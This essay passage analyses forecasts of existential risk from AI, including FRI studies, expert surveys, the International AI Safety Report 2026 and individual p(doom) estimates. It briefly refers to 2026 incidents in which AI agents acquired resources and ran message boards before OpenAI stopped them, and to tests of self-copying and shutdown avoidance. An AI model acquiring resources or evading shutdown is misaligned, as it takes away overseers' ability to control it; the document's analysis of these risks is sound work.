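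FRI then studied the disagreement in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts, who spent weeks examining each other's arguments. By the end, the sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%.

The two groups disagreed mainly about the longer term and about how to reason in general. Sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world has usually changed and wanted strong evidence before predicting an extreme event. The groups didn't expect very different things to happen by 2030, and both came to understand the other side's case, so ignorance of it didn't explain the gap.

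The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. July's agents acquired plenty of resources, but OpenAI was able to stop them, so the incident doesn't settle the question.

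The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and worried participants put it at 40%.

The FRI study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which humanity is rich and comfortable but has no influence over what happens to it. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore not an estimate of gradual disempowerment, and a sceptic could give that figure and still think gradual disempowerment likely.

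Familiarity with AI safety ideas may explain more of the disagreement among ordinary AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that power is useful for almost any goal, and the least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. People may become worried after learning these ideas, or those who already worry may seek them out. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the clusters disagree more about whether AI is a tool or an agent than about whether the subject deserves attention.

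### Forecasts that events overtook

Nobody has a track record at predicting human extinction, but superforecasters and experts have a poor one at predicting AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The bias seems to persist. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. At the doubling time of 4.2 months that the UK AI Security Institute had estimated, 1.5 hours would grow to about six. The experts'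 figure implies doubling about every seven months, so they expected progress to slow. Some of them may have answered before METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May.

The median expert also expected AI to be able to do eight-hour tasks at that reliability by 2030. If the faster trend held, AI would reach that point in early 2027.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate its danger, since better AI may also help with defence and alignment. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked its 2022 forecasts, participants who had done better on short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. But risk estimates that assume there are decades to solve the problem deserve less trust if there are only years.

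### Two international assessments

The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, draws on more than 100 independent experts. It concludes that current systems have begun to show some of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not strongly enough to cause one. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the report describes the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous".

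The report came out in February 2026, before Anthropic's breaches in April, the OpenAI agents' message boards in May, the break-in at Hugging Face and the AISI runs in July. Its conclusions about "current systems" therefore apply to older, less capable models than the ones involved in these incidents. The later evidence doesn't necessarily contradict the report, however, because OpenAI regained control, and the report uses "loss of control" only for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

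The UN's scientific panel wrote its brief after the July break-in and said in the title of its press release that key risk factors "came together in 2026". That is a stronger claim about how the risk is changing than the February report made. But it is not a claim that present systems could take permanent control, and the panel's broader definition of loss of control makes it easier to count a temporary episode.

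### Single numbers from prominent people

Most public discussion quotes individuals rather than surveys. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher figures from two other researchers. These estimates and Christiano's from November have little in common.

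| Person | Probability | Outcome | Period | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | None given | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | About 10% | AI takeover | One year | None |

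If the risk is the same every year, Williams' 70% over three years is about 33% a year and Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Williams' yearly risk is then some thirty times Hubinger's, though his total is only seven times as high. Williams also set a condition that Hubinger did not, so they may disagree partly about what governments will do.

Published lists that give one number per person leave out these details. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), drawing on a list compiled by the campaign group PauseAI, gives 0% for Yann LeCun, about 50% for Christiano and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. But in 2023 Christiano had given separate estimates of 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

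Repeating a number can make it look better supported than it is. The Korea Times credits the 10% to Coxon. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC the same week that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. A reader could easily conclude that three experts had each arrived at 10% independently.

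Chatbots now repeat this figure too. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models had probably learned from published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. So their agreement is no reason to be more confident in the figure, and people who ask a chatbot about the risk may wrongly conclude that experts agree.

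Estimates of very unlikely events also depend heavily on how people state them. In one FRI experiment, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who meant "almost impossible" would have written 0% or 1% in its survey, not 5%. This is a reasonable defense of the survey's 5% median, but it doesn't show whether that estimate is right.

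Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to estimating the chance of catastrophe at all. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. This is a real problem, and it applies to reassuring estimates too. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe in the next decade at 1%, 10% and 50%, and the decade passes safely. They had given that outcome probabilities of 99%, 90% and 50%, so it would be evidence for the first person's estimate over the third's by a factor of only two, and over the second's by a factor of 1.1. Ten safe years would barely distinguish Hubinger from an optimist. Anyone who wants to know sooner which of them to trust would need both to make predictions about smaller events along the way.
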